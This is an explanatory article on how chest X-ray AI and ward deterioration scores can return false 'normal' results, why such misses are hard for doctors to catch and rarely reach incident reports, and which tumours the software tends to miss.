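# When medical AI misses a tumour or underrates a deteriorating patient, and whether the doctor catches it

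## What the tools report and what the doctor is asked to check

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) for two jobs that depend on noticing illness early. One kind of software analyses chest X-rays and marks findings such as a nodule, a small round spot that may be a tumour. Another uses ward patients' electronic records to calculate a deterioration score, an estimate of how likely a patient is to get seriously worse. Both can produce a false negative, which means they miss a sick patient. The X-ray software may return "normal" for an image that shows a tumour, or the deterioration score may stay low while the patient is getting seriously worse. Hospitals mostly rely on a doctor to catch these errors.

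The software is appealing because hospital staff are overstretched. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that chest X-rays make up about 40% of all diagnostic imaging, that the United Kingdom is 30% short of radiologists, and that 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. On the wards, staff look after many patients at once and may miss the first signs of decline. Hundreds of hospitals now use a score called the Epic Deterioration Index, according to Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. Its maker, Epic Systems, also sells the record system that supplies the data.

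### From an image to the word "normal"

*AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* (2025) describes how JF CXR-1, a tuberculosis program used in China, processes an X-ray. The software first standardises the image by boosting the contrast, cropping it to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and subtracting a fixed value from every pixel. A neural network, a program trained on labelled examples, then converts the pixels into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that represent visual patterns. The software uses these maps to draw a heat map, a coloured overlay showing where the suspicious patterns are, and separately to calculate a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning tuberculosis is more likely. The maker's manual calls for further tests when the score is above 0.35.

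General chest tools do the same for many findings at once. Lunit INSIGHT CXR returns a separate score from 0 to 100 for each of ten findings, including nodules, fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (2025) reports that it was trained on 262,445 adult X-rays. Another product, qXR, covers 29 findings.

A tool raises a flag only when one of these scores is above a threshold. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, studied an emergency department where the software scored eight findings from 1 to 100. The manufacturer had fixed the threshold at 50 for all of them, and if every score was 50 or below, the output was "No Findings". The researchers could not see scores below the threshold, so they could not tell a nodule that scored 49 from one that scored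 2.

A "normal" result therefore means only that no finding on the tool's list scored above its threshold. Radiologists have no agreed definition of normal. Some studies count a chest X-ray as normal only if it shows no abnormality at all, not even an old scar, while others also accept minor, harmless changes. Nash and colleagues add that a patient may need further tests even after a normal chest X-ray. For example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan, a far more detailed X-ray examination.

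### From a hospital record to an alert

The simplest deterioration scores need no AI. Britain's National Early Warning Score (NEWS) gives points for abnormal breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature, and for needing extra oxygen. According to *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* (2025), 0 to 4 points is low risk, 5 or 6 is medium, and at 7 the hospital calls its rapid response team, staff who come to the patient's bedside. The score is simple enough for anyone to recalculate, but even the current version, NEWS2, leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, as *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) points out.

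Every 15 minutes, the Epic index takes 31 measures from the patient's record and puts them through a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each measure by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The score represents the risk that the patient will need the rapid response team or intensive care, have a cardiac arrest, or die in hospital. A doctor cannot easily check the arithmetic. As of 2021, according to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, Epic had not made the model's structure, parameters or training public.

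The index also has an alert threshold. At Stanford Hospital, where Gallo and colleagues studied it, a score of 65 automatically alerted the patient's nurse and physician and told them to meet and work through a checklist of possible causes. The hospital had tested how well the index predicted deterioration 6 to 18 hours ahead in 6,232 of its own patients, and picked 65 because that cut-off "maximized precision and recall at 20%". Precision is the share of alerts that are right, and recall is the share of deteriorating patients who get one. If both were 20%, as the phrase suggests, four in five patients who went on to deteriorate set off no alert in that window. A lower threshold would have flagged more of them, but also many more patients who were fine.

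Some systems also filter the alerts that staff see. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a design that sends an alert when the score first crosses the threshold, but not for later crossings in the same episode unless the risk climbs well above its starting value. This spares staff repeated alerts, but the absence of a new alert can mean either that the score is low or that it is high and has already triggered one.

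### Counting the errors

Studies of these tools commonly report four measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test marks as positive. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it marks as negative. Prevalence is the share of the people tested who have the disease. Negative predictive value is the share of "normal" results that are correct, and it matters most to a doctor looking at one such result.

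Suppose a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% is used on 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 60 show cancer. That prevalence of 0.6% is about the rate of lung cancer in LungIMPACT, a large English trial.

| | Tool marks abnormal | Tool marks normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| No cancer | 1,988 | 7,952 | 9,940 |
| Total | 2,042 | 7,958 | 10,000 |

Of the 7,958 "normal" results, 7,952 are right, so the negative predictive value is 99.92%. A tool that called every image normal without analysing it would reach 99.4%, and one that missed half the tumours would reach 99.6% at the same specificity. All three values are high because the disease is so rare that almost every image comes from a patient without it.

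The formula shows why:

negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − prevalence) ÷ [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

Missed cases enter the calculation only through the last term, which shrinks as the prevalence falls. If 20% of the patients had the disease, the same tool's negative predictive value would fall to 97%, and one "normal" result in 33 would be wrong. Partly for this reason, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026), a systematic review of 21 studies, advises against using a negative AI result alone to rule out serious disease.

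In this example, about one in 1,326 of the images that the tool marks normal contains a tumour. A doctor who checked 100 of these images a day would come across a tumour about every 13 working days, with no indication of which image it was in. Of the 2,042 images that the tool flags, only 54 show cancer, or about one in 38.

Lowering the threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms. *Implementing AI-enabled chest X-ray for community-based integrated screening* (2026) describes tuberculosis screening in rural Nigeria with qXR, which scores X-rays from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.5, the software detected 89.4% of confirmed cases with a specificity of 62.8%, and 435 people needed a follow-up laboratory test. At 0.3, specificity fell to 29.8% and the number of tests rose to 738.

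The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a tool gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen well one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* (2026) reports that the AUC for lung cancer ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 when Ahmed Maiter and colleagues compared seven commercial chest X-ray tools on the same images. The AUC is useful for comparing products, but it summarises performance over all possible thresholds, so it does not show how many tumours a tool misses at the threshold a hospital has set.

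### What the doctor sees when the tool is wrong

"Physician in the loop" is the usual term for having a doctor review the AI's output and make the final decision. Official advice relies heavily on this. NICE, which advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and technology, says that centres already using AI on chest X-rays requested by family doctors may continue only with clinician review and under formal evaluation. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, tells clinicians always to check an AI result before making a clinical decision.

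Doctors reviewing AI output can go wrong in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to follow the output even when their own judgement or the evidence points elsewhere. Automation neglect is the tendency to give the output less weight than its accuracy warrants. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School told Radiology Today (2025) that radiologists working with AI show both. How much either tendency can affect a review depends on what the doctor sees, which varies a good deal between working arrangements.

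In the most limited arrangement, the AI only sorts the queue, notifying the department about suspicious images so that someone reads them first. Under the US rule for such software, which FindLaw reproduces, the program does not point to any spot on the image or remove cases from the queue, and ordinary care remains the default for every patient. When the tool misses a tumour, the image stays unflagged in its usual place in the queue, and a doctor still reads it in full, though no sooner than usual. It is less clear whether the doctor reads it as alertly as they would have without the AI. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, their report on LungIMPACT, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) worry about vigilance fatigue, in which a long run of flagged images makes the reader less likely to notice a tumour in an image that the AI has labelled normal.

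Hospitals often also display the AI's output while the doctor reads the image. In LungIMPACT, reporters could always see the marked-up images, whether or not the software was also sorting the queue that day. The displayed output can be wrong in several ways. AuntMinnie shows the X-ray of an 86-year-old woman with a Golden S sign, a classic shadow in which a collapsed part of the lung curves around a central tumour. Three devices found nothing. A fourth outlined the right area but labelled it as a collapsed segment of lung, with no mention of cancer. On another patient's image, a device labelled two nodules as infection. A wrong label like these still draws the doctor's eye to the right place, but it also offers a harmless explanation. If the device marks nothing, the doctor isn't directed to any area and has some reason to stop looking.

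A third option is to use the AI as a second reader. Breast screening programmes in several countries have two people read every mammogram, and *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening* (2025) evaluated AI in place of one of them. If the AI and the first human reader agree, their joint decision stands. If they disagree, which researchers call discordance, a second human reads the case. So when the AI misses a cancer that the first reader has spotted, the error has a good chance of being caught. If both miss it, they agree, and nobody looks again. The protection therefore depends on how often the two readers fail on the same cases, known as correlated errors. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) also tried adding the AI to the usual human readings. This avoids the danger because every case still gets those readings,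 but it adds work instead of saving any.

The AI may also report normal images by itself. The company Oxipit holds a European CE mark, which a medical device needs to be sold there, for software that does this with chest X-rays. This remains illegal in the United Kingdom, where radiation rules require a human to sign off each report. Developers set a low threshold for flagging an image as abnormal in this use. Nash and colleagues cite sensitivities above 99%, but specificities between 28% and 67%. If those figures carried over to the 10,000 X-rays above, the AI would miss fewer than one tumour, and radiologists would still have to read about 3,300 to 7,200 healthy chests. But when the tool misses something, no radiologist sees the image. The doctor who ordered it receives a report with the word "normal" and would have to doubt that report to ask for a second look. The hospital also has no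 human report to compare with the AI's, which is how it would usually find the error. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample.

On a ward with a threshold alert, staff receive no message, not even "normal", when a patient scores below the threshold. The Epic index produces 96 scores per patient per day, with the threshold set at 65. In the group that Gallo and colleagues followed, 9,125 of 9,896 patients never reached 65 during their stay. In most arrangements, someone still has to open, read and sign an X-ray that AI has wrongly labelled "normal", so the doctor has a chance to disagree, but a missing alert doesn't prompt any such review. In the EU's AI Act, *Article 14* (European Commission, 2026) requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output and to disregard, override or reverse it, which is of little use to a nurse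 who has received no output.

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on programs that advise clinicians, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), describes two kinds of error from automation bias. Errors of commission come from following wrong advice, and errors of omission come from "failing to act because of not being prompted to do so". When the software misses a patient's decline, staff have to notice it some other way, such as through a routine round of vital signs, a worried relative, or a nurse who thinks the patient looks worse than an hour ago. This can be quicker than waiting for the software. The data behind ward scores often enter the record late or inconsistently, according to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026), and clinicians often pick up subtle signs before the score changes.

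## Case scenarios and incident reports

Detailed public accounts of a doctor accepting an AI tool's incorrect "normal" result are hard to find. The fullest is a hypothetical case in the Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026). The Society helps doctors who face negligence claims, and it wrote the case to support its call for developers to share the liability.

### An invented case of missed lung cancer

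A 64-year-old man has had a dry cough for three months, and his family doctor (GP) sends him for a chest X-ray to rule out cancer. AI software screens the image first and highlights nothing. This reassures Dr A, the consultant radiologist who then reads the X-ray. Dr A notices that the right hilum, where the airways and blood vessels enter the lung, is prominent. In the report, Dr A attributes this to an unfolded aorta, a usually harmless lengthening of the body's main artery, and mentions no other significant abnormality.

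The GP sees an encouraging report that doesn't advise more imaging, and treats the man for possible acid reflux. His symptoms persist, and six months later another X-ray and a CT scan show a squamous cell carcinoma, a common type of lung cancer, that has spread to his bones. Doctors can offer only palliative treatment, and he dies a few months later. A negligence claim follows his death, and a second look at the first X-ray reveals an abnormality that should have led to further tests.

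Someone could have caught the error at several points:

| Point in the case | What happens | What could have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| AI screening | The software highlights nothing | A lower threshold, if the hilum scored just below the cut-off |
| Radiologist's reading | Dr A sees the hilum and blames the aorta | Comparing it with an older X-ray, or recommending a CT scan |
| GP's decision | The GP treats reflux | Asking about the hilum, or ordering a CT scan for an unexplained cough |
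| Follow-up | The symptoms persist | Seeing the man again within weeks and repeating the imaging |

Dr A, the radiologist, had the best chance of catching the error, having looked at the suspicious area, but decided it was only the aorta. Dr A might have been slower to decide this if the software had marked the hilum. The GP had less chance, because GPs usually work from the written report, and this one gave little cause for alarm. Dr A relied partly on the software, and the GP relied on Dr A, so the software's error weakened both later checks, although the three checks appeared separate.

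The Society simply states that the AI result reassured Dr A, which would be hard to establish in a real case. Radiologists missed tumours long before they had AI, and Dr A might have blamed the aorta without it. Nobody can repeat the reading to find out, because Dr A now knows about the cancer. Whoever re-examined the first X-ray also knew about the tumour and was looking for it. The scenario shows a plausible way for an AI miss to lead to a death, with a recognisable decision at each step. It doesn't show how often this happens, which would require counting how many of the AI's misses radiologists also miss.

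### A real patient with a reassuring score

No public investigation appears to cover a patient whom an AI deterioration score rated as low risk. The closest documented case is a 2017 death involving a points score that nurses recorded on paper. England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) investigated it in *Recognising and responding to critically unwell patients*.

A 58-year-old woman came to an emergency department with severe abdominal pain, 13 days after emergency surgery for a perforated ulcer. The department used its own version of NEWS, with different thresholds from the national one. From 14:10 to 16:10 she scored 2, which the hospital's guidelines classed as low risk. During that time a junior doctor noted that she was "very dehydrated", with sunken eyes and low urine output. The score includes none of these signs.

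At 17:10 the patient's blood pressure fell and her score rose to 7, which meant high risk. Fluids through a drip raised her blood pressure and brought the score down. In the early evening her blood pressure fell again, staff gave her a second litre of fluid, and by 20:10 she scored 3. Staff now regarded her as low risk and sent her to a surgical ward with a porter but no nurse or doctor. Ward staff tried repeatedly to measure her blood pressure but could not get a reading. A critical care nurse reached her at 23:10. She died at 04:45 with a bowel obstruction caused by scar tissue.

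The score of 3 fairly summarised her vital signs at that moment, but it was low partly because the fluids were holding up her blood pressure while the obstruction remained. HSIB found no evidence that staff had connected the better score with the fluids, which were charted on a separate sheet of paper. Staff told the investigators that the falling score had reassured them, and that she was alert and did not look the way they expected a deteriorating patient to look. The handover checklist included her latest score but not the earlier 7, and the ward nurses did not know that her score had gone up and down.

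Doctors had a chance to step in. The hospital's rules for a score of 7 called for a discussion with a senior doctor and a review by the critical care outreach team, but in practice that team did not cover the emergency department. The nurse said he had shown the low blood pressure to the junior doctor and the consultant, but neither recalled hearing about the high score. Both went to the patient's bedside, but they said they went to persuade her to stay in hospital, because she wanted to leave. A blood result that arrived at 18:23 pointed to severe dehydration, but it seems nobody recognised this until the critical care nurse did almost five hours later.

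An AI score that used laboratory results might have stayed high because of the abnormal blood test. It could still mislead staff in the same way if they looked only at the latest value, since treatment can improve vital signs without curing the illness.

Staff can also override a score that is right. *Della Calvey* (Saunders, 2026), a report by the senior coroner for Gwent in Wales, describes the death of a 78-year-old woman whom paramedics visited at home in January 2025. Her NEWS score was 5. A paramedic and staff at the local health board decided they could safely lower it to 3 because she had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition that often reduces blood oxygen, but nobody knew her normal oxygen level. A score of 5 would have required admission to an acute hospital. Instead she stayed at home, with advice to see her GP, and died of sepsis six days later.

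Hospitals count on this freedom to overrule a tool that misses something, but here staff used it to cancel a warning. Saunders heard evidence that such downgrades were not unusual. The inquest concluded that Calvey should have gone to hospital, but it could not determine that admission would probably have saved her.

### What the incident databases contain

Regulators collect reports of device problems to spot patterns that no single hospital would see. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps its reports in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that may involve their devices, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Reporting is voluntary for individual doctors and patients.

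Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, matched 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports: a laboratory system that identifies microbes and an app-based blood glucose monitor. Neither does anything like reading chest X-rays or scoring ward patients. Babic and colleagues point out that the makers of these two products may just be more diligent about reporting, and that MAUDE does not record how often a device is used. The counts therefore don't show that the two products are especially dangerous, and nobody can turn them into an error rate.

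All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and about a third lacked the date. Two were classed as deaths, but neither report attributed the death to the device.

Reviews of other samples also don't measure how often devices fail. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, in which 16% described actual harm and 4% described near misses. These are percentages of the reports that people chose or had to file, so a device that misses one tumour in ten could produce the same figures as one that misses half.

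Many researchers start from the FDA's list of authorised devices, so their studies may not include ward scores at all. According to *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, the FDA had cleared only two general early warning scores by October 2024, the Rothman Index and eCART. Studies based on the list would therefore leave out the Epic Deterioration Index.

British records are harder to search. In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 regulators' databases and found that most had no label for AI devices. Users can search the UK register only by manufacturer and device type, and it does not disclose product names. The regulator publishes safety alerts in a separate list, which also has limited search. A radiologist who suspected that a chest X-ray tool was missing tumours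 would have no easy way to check whether other hospitals had noticed the same problem.

For *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, Taylor (2025) searched Pennsylvania's statewide patient safety reporting system for cases involving AI. The state's Patient Safety Authority says it has identified very few reports that describe AI as a cause or contributing factor. It warns that the true number could be higher, because staff may not mention the AI or may not know that their software uses it.

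The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a broader monitor that uses AI to classify news articles. It counts harm that has occurred as an "incident" and harm that could plausibly occur as a "hazard". It lists the Medical Protection Society's warning as a hazard, under the title *UK Doctors and NHS Face Legal Risks Over AI Errors in Healthcare*, with a note that no specific harm from AI has yet been reported.

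### Why a miss seldom becomes a report

An AI error is easiest to report when someone sees it happen. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* concerns a sepsis alert at a Nevada hospital that reportedly set off urgent treatment, including intravenous fluids, for an older patient with a dialysis catheter. A nurse objected that the fluids could cause a dangerous overload, and a physician ordered a different treatment. If the system had instead missed a case of sepsis, there would have been no alert for the nurse to question.

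Failures of surgical tools also tend to be easy to notice, because a surgical team can often tell within hours that an operation has gone wrong. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found that the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events involving a sinus surgery navigation system since its maker added AI, compared with eight in the device's previous three or so years on the market. The reports don't prove that the AI was at fault.

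A missed tumour takes much longer to be discovered than a wrong drug dose. In the second invented case in the Medical Protection Society's paper, an AI tool wrongly recommends a higher dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and a GP follows the advice. A week later the patient is in hospital with internal bleeding, and a blood test shows that the dose was too high. In the X-ray case, nobody finds the cancer for six months. By then the man has had new scans, and his doctors are busy treating him. To file a report about the software, someone would have to go back to the first X-ray, recognise the miss and find out that AI had screened the image. The Medical Protection Society expects it may take years to learn how many claims the current growth in medical AI will produce.

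The AI's output may also be missing if the hospital stored only the radiologist's signed report. Even a stored "No Findings" result may not include the scores behind it. Running the old X-ray through the current software may not reproduce the error, because the software may have changed since. One analysis cited in *From model failure to system harm* found that 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received version updates.

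If someone files a report, they are likely to describe a human mistake, because Dr A signed the X-ray report. On the wards, England's serious-incident system logged 968 cases of "sub-optimal care of the deteriorating patient" in the year to March 2018, according to HSIB. That category describes the care, so it would not show whether a low score had reassured the staff.

A few misses do reach MAUDE. In 2019 a patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, a service that uses CT scans to assess blood flow to the heart. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and doctors concluded from another scan that the first result was a false negative. The company reported an injury, then investigated and attributed the error to one of its analysts, not to the software. Babic and colleagues treat the case as a misclassified report. For a patient or a doctor, though, the analyst was part of the service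 that returned the wrong result, and the company that attributed the error to the analyst also sold the service.

Another reason is that a miss may not count as a malfunction. Babic and colleagues describe a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. The estimate may still have been sound, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device gave 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 had the disease, something would clearly be wrong, but no single result would prove it. Similarly, a chest X-ray tool with a sensitivity of 90% should miss about one tumour in ten, so a single miss is consistent with the tool working as its maker promised.

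Finding out whether a tool misses too many patients means comparing its output with what happened to a large number of them. A University of Michigan study did this for Epic's sepsis prediction algorithm by checking its alerts against patients' records, and found that it had missed most cases of sepsis. The OECD monitor's entry based on the study, *Epic Sepsis Prediction Algorithm Fails to Accurately Detect Deadly Infections in Hospitals* (2021), classes the misses as an incident, although it identifies no injured patient.

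## Which tumours chest X-ray AI marks as normal

Ahmed Maiter and colleagues made this kind of comparison for lung cancer in 2026, at a hospital trust in Sheffield, England. In *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection*, they collected chest X-rays that GPs had requested for 5,235 adults between July 2020 and February 2021, and ran seven commercial AI devices on every image. After the X-rays were taken, the trust's lung cancer team had confirmed cancer in 1.6% of the patients. The tumour was visible in hindsight on 72 of the X-rays, or 1.4%.

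The most sensitive device marked 56 of these 72 tumours (77.8%) and the least sensitive marked 15 (20.8%). Specificity ranged from 58.9% to 98.4%. Negative predictive values differed little between devices, from 98.7% to 99.7%, because so few of the patients had a visible tumour.

The radiologists who originally reported the X-rays named a tumour in 59.7% of the visible cases. Three devices found more tumours than the radiologists and four found fewer, but every device raised more false alarms than they did, by between 10 and 2,039. The 59.7% figure probably understates how often the radiologists suspected cancer. In an earlier study of X-rays from the same hospital and months, *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, Maiter, Hocking and colleagues (2023) counted any suspicious finding in the report, such as a collapsed lobe. By that measure,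 the radiologists had picked up 80% of the visible cancers.

The devices' sensitivity figures count tumour labels, so a device that outlined a tumour but called it infection presumably scored a miss. A sensitivity of 20.8% therefore doesn't mean that four in five patients with a visible tumour got a "normal" result.

The devices also disagreed about which X-rays showed a tumour. AuntMinnie reports a Fleiss kappa of 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Whether the AI marks a patient's tumour therefore depends partly on which product the hospital bought. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) reports that all seven devices had the European CE mark. The study covered one hospital and one X-ray system. With 72 tumours, each device's sensitivity could be off by about ten percentage points either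 way, but the gap between the best and worst devices was far larger.

AI did better in an earlier comparison of seven tools, where four beat the average of 17 radiologists at detecting lung nodules (Diagnostic Imaging, *Four Out of Seven AI Algorithms Offer Better Lung Nodule Detection*). But 144 of the 386 patients in that study had a nodule, whereas about one in 73 patients in Sheffield had a visible tumour.

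Vision-language models, which take an image and write text about it, did poorly in a recent test. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* covers an August 2026 Kobe University study of six such models, some general-purpose and some built for medical images. The study used 154 X-rays that each showed one nodule, on average 17 mm across, and 93 without any. The best model, LLaVA-Rad, mentioned 27% of the nodules, and another mentioned only one nodule. Five of the models were asked only for a concise report and might have done better if asked about nodules. The six were also small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini, so their results are a poor guide to how the strongest current ones would do. The results do show that a fluent report with no mention of a nodule is weak evidence that there isn't one.

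### What the "normal" results contain

The Sheffield study started with the X-rays of patients with cancer, whereas *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) started with X-rays that the software classified as normal. It reports a 12-month silent trial at five NHS hospital sites, in which the AI processed patients' X-rays but the staff treating them didn't see its output. The software was an earlier version of Annalise, one of the seven devices in the Sheffield study. It processed 63,083 adult X-rays and classified 12,422 (20%) as normal. Its sensitivity for abnormalities of any kind was 97% and its specificity 35%, so it also flagged most of the X-rays that had no abnormality.

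The researchers compared the AI's output with the radiologists' reports, which a language program had sorted into normal and abnormal. The AI called about 750 X-rays normal that the program had labelled abnormal, a figure calculated from the researchers' percentages. In 412 of these cases, the program had mislabelled the report. Experts reviewed the remaining disagreements and judged that 31 were clinically significant misses, most of them subtle lesions or lesions that overlapped other structures.

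Storey and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.05%, or 31 of all 63,083 X-rays. For a doctor looking at a "normal" result, the relevant rate is 31 of the 12,422 X-rays the AI marked as normal, which is 0.25% or one in 400. That is still low, and it covers significant findings of every kind, not just tumours. But it is a minimum, because the experts reviewed only the cases where the AI and the radiologist disagreed. If both missed a tumour, the X-ray counted as a correct "normal". The Sheffield researchers could find such cases because they had later diagnoses to check against.

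Misses also differ in how much harm they can do. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, compared the AI's misses with radiologists' misses on X-rays from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists judged 1,231 of the X-rays abnormal. The original reports had caught 87.2% of these, and the researchers set the AI's threshold so that it caught the same share. The AI and the reports therefore each missed 158. A radiologist graded each miss without knowing whether it came from the AI or the original report.

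| Grade of the missed finding | Missed by AI | Missed in radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 158 | 158 |

The grader called a miss "critical" if they would have phoned the referring doctor at once, checked the patient's file to see whether someone had already acted, or written that the patient needed follow-up imaging. The AI made about twice as many critical misses. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner suggests this is because radiologists interpret an image in light of the patient's clinical situation and the AI doesn't. For example, a radiologist who knows that a patient has been coughing blood will look harder at a faint shadow.

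The AI was set to match the radiologists' sensitivity only for the test, and nobody proposes using the software that way. When Plesner and colleagues lowered the threshold until the AI caught at least 95.4% of abnormal X-rays, its critical misses fell to the radiologists' level or below. Software therefore has to catch more abnormalities than a radiologist does before its "normal" is as safe as the radiologist's.

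### Faint and hidden tumours

A chest X-ray flattens the whole depth of the chest into one picture. Each pixel records how much of the beam got through the body at that point, so a tumour appears only as a change in the combined shadow of ribs, muscle, heart and blood vessels. If that change is slight, or a rib's edge runs across it, the network detects only a weak pattern and its score stays below the threshold for flagging the X-ray.

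Some abnormalities can't be seen on a chest X-ray. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* paired 1,707 X-rays with CT scans of the same patients taken within two weeks. Radiologists confirmed 3,573 abnormalities on CT, then looked for them on the X-rays and could see only 55.4%. Researchers usually leave out the invisible ones when they calculate sensitivity, which is a fair way to test the software. For example, *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* excluded all nodules smaller than 6 mm. But the patient still has the disease, and neither the AI nor the doctor can rule it out from that X-ray.

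The hilum, where the invented patient in the Medical Protection Society's case had his tumour, is a known blind spot, as are the tops of the lungs and the strip beside the heart and great vessels. Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen (2025), in *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*, cite earlier work in which sensitivity in such places was 50% to 64%. Their own cases come from patients in Wales who were later found to have lung cancer. One of them, a 71-year-old former smoker, had an X-ray that cut off the bottom of her lungs, so staff took a second image of just that part. The AI marked nothing on the first image and a nodule on the second. The radiologist reported both as normal, and ten months later a CT scan showed a mass at the right hilum, by then stage IV cancer. Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues think the exposure, coverage or zoom of the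 second image may explain why the AI's results differed.

Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of visibility on a much larger scale in *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*. They used a Japanese screening programme in which two doctors read each X-ray. From 320,329 examinations, they analysed 1,847 in which the doctors had suspected lung cancer. A radiologist graded each lesion from 1 (very subtle) to 4 (well visible), and the researchers ran three AI models on the images. All three models found fewer lesions as visibility fell, with the sharpest drop from grade 2 to grade 1. Only 9% of the lesions were grade 1, but another 34% were grade 2.

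Even so, the models found 62.5% to 77.3% of all the lesions, while the first human readers found 59.3%, although the readers could often compare the image with an older one and the models could not. The models also raised many more false alarms, at least 65 per 1,000 normal examinations compared with 2 for the doctors. The comparison is limited because the lesions were suspected rather than confirmed cancers, and because the study included only lesions that a human had spotted, which excludes any tumours that both doctors missed. The developer of the models, LPIXEL, also took part in the research.

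Other evidence also shows that software finds tumours doctors overlook. In many of the Welsh cases, the AI marked the right area months or years before the diagnosis, on an X-ray that a radiologist reported as showing no abnormality. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports that a multinational study found 209 undiagnosed lung malignancies by running AI on nearly 500,000 routine X-rays. Finding these tumours is a benefit to weigh against the software's misses, though the count doesn't show how many it missed.

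### Large tumours outside the training set

In the 2023 Sheffield study, most of the missed tumours that were visible on the X-ray were large. The software, Samsung's Auto Lung Nodule Detection, gave a negative result for 34 of 92 patients with cancer. In 12 of them, the cancer was not visible on the X-ray even in hindsight. Of the other 22, 14 had a mass more than 30 mm across, and four had a lung lobe that had collapsed behind a blocking tumour.

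Maiter and colleagues point out that the developers trained the software on nodules, which are by definition smaller than 30 mm, and not on masses or indirect signs such as lung collapse. A 5 cm tumour is obvious to a radiologist but doesn't resemble the small round spots in the training images. In one patient, the software marked the end of a normal first rib and missed the cancer lower in the same lung. In another, it marked a pacemaker and missed a nodule at the hilum.

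A doctor could easily catch errors like these, because the tumour is large and the software's mark is plainly wrong, but only if the doctor reads the whole image. Looking only for subtle cases and leaving the obvious ones to the software is the wrong way round for a tool like this, which can miss obvious tumours.

The Samsung product dates from 2021 or earlier, and many current tools look for masses and lung collapse as well as nodules, but some of the weakness may remain. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* tested two commercial systems on CT scans, where overlap is much less of a problem, in 102 patients with 353 nodules or masses. The AI did worse on large masses, on central tumours and in patients with several nodules, while the radiologists had more trouble with hazy, faint nodules. CT software is a different product, so this is only weak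 evidence of how X-ray software performs, but the pattern matches the one in Sheffield.

An average can hide a weakness like this. Suppose 90 of 100 tumours are nodules and the software finds 81 of them, while the other ten show up as a collapsed lobe and it finds two. Its overall sensitivity is 83%, but its sensitivity for tumours that show up as a collapsed lobe is only 20%. Most studies include far too few patients of this kind to measure the second figure with any confidence. Even the comparison of seven devices included only 72 visible tumours of all types, and Hall notes that it did not analyse individual lesions quantitatively.

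### Thresholds and training labels

Sometimes the software detects a tumour but gives the X-ray too low a score to flag it. Plesner and colleagues' study includes a 67-year-old woman whose tumour looked like a pleural plaque, a usually harmless thickened patch on the lining of the lung. The AI marked her X-ray as normal when its threshold was set to catch 98% of abnormal X-rays, but flagged it when the threshold was set to catch 99%. The radiologist had reported the shadow and referred her for a CT scan.

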